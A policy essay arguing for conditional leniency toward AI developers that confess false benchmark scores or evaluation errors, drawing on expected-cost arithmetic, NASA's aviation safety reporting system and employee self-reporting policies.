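A company is less likely to admit an innocent mistake if the penalty for confessing is the same as the penalty for being caught. Suppose a false score has brought in $50 million, exposure would cost the company $250 million in total, and a company that keeps quiet has a one-in-five chance of being caught. If it keeps quiet, it breaks even on average. If it confesses and pays the same $250 million, it loses $200 million overall.

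Even a small fine for confessing could be too much here. If the company confesses and gives back the $50 million, it breaks even, as it would on average by keeping quiet. Any further penalty makes silence cheaper. If a company caught concealing the misreport had to pay $400 million, keeping quiet would leave it $30 million worse off on average. A regulator could then fine it up to $30 million for confessing without making silence cheaper.

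Aviation uses leniency of this kind. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes details that identify the reporter. If the Federal Aviation Administration later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it will generally not impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided the report arrived within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime or an accident, and the reporter must not have been found in violation during the previous five years.

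NASA is a good recipient for pilots' safety reports because it doesn't punish pilots. A similar system for AI could collect confidential reports of near misses, such as a grader bug that a team fixed the day before launch. Other developers could then check their own graders for the same bug.

A developer that reports its own published error should get a lighter penalty, but it can't keep the error confidential. NASA can share the lesson from a pilot's mistake without naming the pilot, but readers of a false score need to know which model it belongs to.

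The usual objection to leniency is that it lets companies stay careless. Suppose a company saves $2 million at each launch by skipping its checks, earns another $5 million from an inflated score, then claims to discover the error a month later and confesses. If confessing cancels every consequence, the company gains $7 million per launch and also gets credit for honesty.

Aviation's conditions address much of this objection. The five-year rule stops people from relying on forgiveness repeatedly, and the ten-day limit discourages them from waiting to see whether anyone notices. An AI developer should also have to give up what it earned from the false score, compensate customers who lost money, and add the missing check. If the same kind of fault happens again, the earlier admission should count as proof that the company knew of the risk.

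The case for leniency is strongest when only insiders could find the error, as with a leak in private training data or a fault in an unpublished safety test, because without a confession the error might stay hidden and people could be hurt. The case is much weaker when a journalist or rival has already found the problem, because the confession reveals little new, or when the company is reporting its third failure to run the same easy check. A company that falsified a score and confesses only after learning that an employee has gone to the authorities should get no leniency.

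The same reasoning applies to staff. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages employees to report problems early, even if they aren't sure the problems count as misconduct, and lists retaliation as a form of misconduct. A ban on retaliation helps an engineer who reports a manager. It offers less protection to an engineer who reports their own bug, because the company can say it fired them for the bug and not for the report. Employers should promise in advance that nobody will lose their job over an honest evaluation error they report promptly. The promise should not cover someone who ignored a warning or hid the error for months.
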